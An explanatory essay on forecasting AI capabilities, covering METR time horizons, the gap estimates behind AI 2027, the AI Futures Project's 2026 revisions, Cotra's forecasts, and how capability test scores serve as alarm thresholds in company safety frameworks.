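Repeated measurements would distinguish the equal-rate model from the half-rate model, but slowly. METR puts the historical uncertainty in its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction. Nobody yet has open-ended measurements that good, but if they existed and their errors were independent, the measured change between two dates would have a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. The two models' predictions diverge by one doubling every eight months, so the difference would take about a year to exceed two standard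 errors.

Slower growth is much harder to tell from a ceiling. After 20 months, the half-rate model gives 5.7 hours and the ceiling model 6.6, a difference too small for any current test to detect. Recent growth is a better clue, because between months 12 and 20 the horizon doubles in the half-rate model but rises by only about half in the ceiling model. Experts would have to grade old and new AI models' work together, because a change in grading standards could otherwise look like a ceiling.

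### The gaps in *AI 2027*

Forecasters have mostly allowed for the gap by estimating it piece by piece. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this approach in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind *AI 2027*, to estimate when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks with objective scores. The forecasters first estimated when models would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human on each task. They then listed what real work requires that the benchmark doesn't, and estimated how many months each item would take at the 2024 rate of progress. They added up these estimates and adjusted for AI speeding up its own development. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made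 separate estimates.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 months | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised company work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

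These estimates are medians. The third row is closest to the step from measurable to open-ended work, and its estimates differ sixfold. Lifland's 80% interval for it was 0.8 to 45 months. The method assumes a lognormal distribution, so a median of 6 months with that interval implies a mean of about 21 months, because the gap could be very long but can't be shorter than zero. Adding up the medians therefore understates the expected delay.

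Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032. Both used the same forecast for RE-Bench, so the difference came entirely from their estimates of what comes after the benchmark. The method shows where forecasters disagree, but it can include only the gaps people think of. People once thought chess was much closer to general reasoning than it turned out to be, and "anything else" is a guess about mistakes of that kind. The definition of a superhuman coder also leaves out choosing which experiments to run, so the table covers only part of the progress needed to produce an AI researcher.

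### Three revisions in 2026

In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The update shortened the assumed doubling time to 4–4.5 months, a change with some basis in data. It also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. With steady doubling, the shorter horizon requirement alone brings the date forward by six or seven months, and no benchmark can show whether that requirement is right.

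By August, the AI Futures Project had concluded that the time horizon was a weak basis for forecasting unmeasured abilities, because there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. METR had pointed out another weakness in January. The AI Futures Project's earlier model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon might be easier than the last. There is little data on the size of that effect, but it could move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

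The group therefore gave most weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = D · log2[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *D* at 5 months, which puts the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. Uplift is closer than a benchmark to what the group wants to predict, but harder to measure. If today's true uplift were 1.2, the upper end of the range that Kokotajlo took from METR's trial, the wait would be 33 months. Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on staff surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so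 they aren't strictly comparable.

The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup at least that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. The forecasters all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%.

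That is a very large change to base mainly on one report. The 1.7 depends on METR's central estimate of the acceleration. At the low end of METR's range, with the same share due to AI, the speedup from AI would be only 1.24. The underlying index covers well-specified tasks, while a superhuman AI researcher needs excellent judgment. The group extrapolates research taste separately, but some of its evidence on taste is also from measurable tasks. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on verifiable tests of taste. If taste on those tests doesn't carry over to choosing real research directions, the forecast will be too early.

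### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for software show that errors can be large even without accounting for open-ended work. In January, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. In March, after a new model's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours.

In November, the reported level was about 40 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 50 hours by the end of December, which is about twice Cotra's first guess and at most half the revised one. This comparison is provisional because the year isn't over and METR's task set has changed. But it suggests that Cotra overcorrected, which is easy to do when one very noisy measurement seems to refute a forecast.

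Cotra also doubts that horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks, because long projects can be split into shorter ones. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project into self-contained pieces could itself take two months. That planning is much harder to check than the pieces, so a software horizon of several months might depend on judgment that short software tasks don't test.

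### Errors on clear and unclear questions

If measured results are easier to predict, forecasts of benchmark scores should have smaller errors than forecasts of other outcomes. The record of such forecasts is short, and most of it comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which also reports results from a 2025 forecasting survey.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
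|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 (survey) | About half the actual figure | |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Horizon on easily verified software tasks, relative to METR's tasks (Greenblatt) | 4 times as long | About 20 times |
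| Speedup of AI progress due to AI, November 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Under 4% chance of 1.7 or more | About 1.7 |

Errors in percentages and dollars are easier to compare when converted to months of progress. With β = 0.6 and a four-month doubling time, both SWE-bench forecasts were about four months too optimistic. The survey's revenue forecast was too low by a factor of two, which is under four months of growth for a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had, and almost eight months for one whose revenue triples. The survey's errors on benchmarks and revenue were therefore roughly similar in size but in opposite directions. Lowering the revenue forecast because of disappointing SWE-bench results would have made it less accurate.

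Revenue is easy to count, however. The last two rows are better examples of questions that are hard to score, and they also have the largest surprises. Greenblatt's error is equivalent to about nine months of progress and concerns the gap itself, since Greenblatt had underestimated how far ahead models would be on tasks where they can write their own tests and keep fixing whatever fails. But the outcomes in both rows are estimates, and Greenblatt's comes largely from personal experiments and other people's demonstrations.

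This uncertainty makes forecasts of unmeasured abilities hard to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that uplift was behind schedule at the end of 2025, but mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood when they made the forecast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its biggest error was about AI's public prominence, then wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. Grading is also hard when the forecast itself is unclear, even if the outcome is known. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of *AI 2027*'s model, but at 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error.

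No comparable survey results for 2026 are available yet. Six questions can't establish a general rule, but they do suggest adding more uncertainty when using a benchmark to forecast an unmeasured ability. Lifland has done this by hand, moving the median date for a superhuman coder from the model's December 2028 to 2030. Lifland was glad of the adjustment in August, but by November the evidence was against it. An allowance for the unknown should therefore probably widen a forecast in both directions instead of only delaying it.

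### Test scores as alarms

AI companies use measured results both to predict dates and to decide when to act. Kwa and colleagues note that many have committed to choosing protections based on tests of specific abilities. Under a typical *safety framework*, a company names a dangerous ability, picks a test that is easier to run than a direct test of that ability, and sets an alert threshold, a score at which it must investigate further or add safeguards.

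The threshold has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and the company tests its models every three months. Models must then cross the threshold at least nine months before the danger begins, because a crossing could go undetected for up to three months. With a four-month doubling time, nine months is 2.25 doublings. If the danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours, the threshold should therefore be about 8 hours.

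This assumes that the test measures the dangerous ability itself. If the test measures software ability but the danger comes from open-ended work, the warning time also depends on how far open-ended ability lags behind software ability. If the lag were a constant 20 months, a company could wait until the software score reached 40 hours and still have more than enough time, but with no lag it would have no time left. A company that doesn't know the lag has to plan for the shortest plausible one, so its alarm will come years too early if the lag turns out to be 56 months.

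How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. If responding costs *C*, and prevents a loss of *M* whenever the danger is real, responding is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds

p = C / M

If the loss is 50 times the cost, the company should respond at any probability above 2%, even though up to 49 in 50 alarms would be false. If the safeguards prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 4%. The formula leaves out the harm from frequent false alarms, which may lead staff and governments to stop taking alarms seriously.

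A cheaper first response is to pay experts to test the open-ended ability directly. Suppose the chance of danger after an alarm is 10%, and the experts are right 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real. If they find the ability, the chance of danger rises to 31%. If they don't, it falls to 2.7%, which is still above the 2% threshold. A review this accurate could therefore give the company reason to hurry, but a negative result wouldn't justify doing nothing.

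### Ruling abilities out

Low scores may support firmer conclusions than high ones. If models generally do better on tasks with clear instructions and instant feedback, a model that fails those tasks will almost certainly fail a vaguer version of the same work. A forecaster can infer this without knowing how far unmeasured abilities lag behind measured ones, as long as models do learn measurable work first. An evaluator can then use a cheap test to rule out an ability that would be very expensive to test directly.

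Failure on an easy test is evidence that a model can't do harder work only if the test covers something the harder work requires. In 2025, ChatGPT failed to produce a correct proof for Ernest Ryu but was already a useful research partner, so its failures ruled out little beyond reliable proving. The evaluators must also get the model's best performance, and the 30-minute test in First Proof's second batch fell far short of doing so. Redwood Research similarly found that better supporting software greatly improved results on very large tasks.

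When models pass nearly everything in a test, which is called *saturation*, the test no longer produces the low scores that the argument relies on. According to Cotra, METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A handful of hard tasks can't rule out much. If a model fails five out of five, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.55^5 is about 0.05).

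Evaluators can write harder tests, but METR says that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models may be able to do within one or two years. Tests that stay difficult for longer are expensive. Just timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Anthropic's automated tests had been enough to show that earlier models fell short of the company's next danger level for AI research, but in early 2026 Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. So Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.
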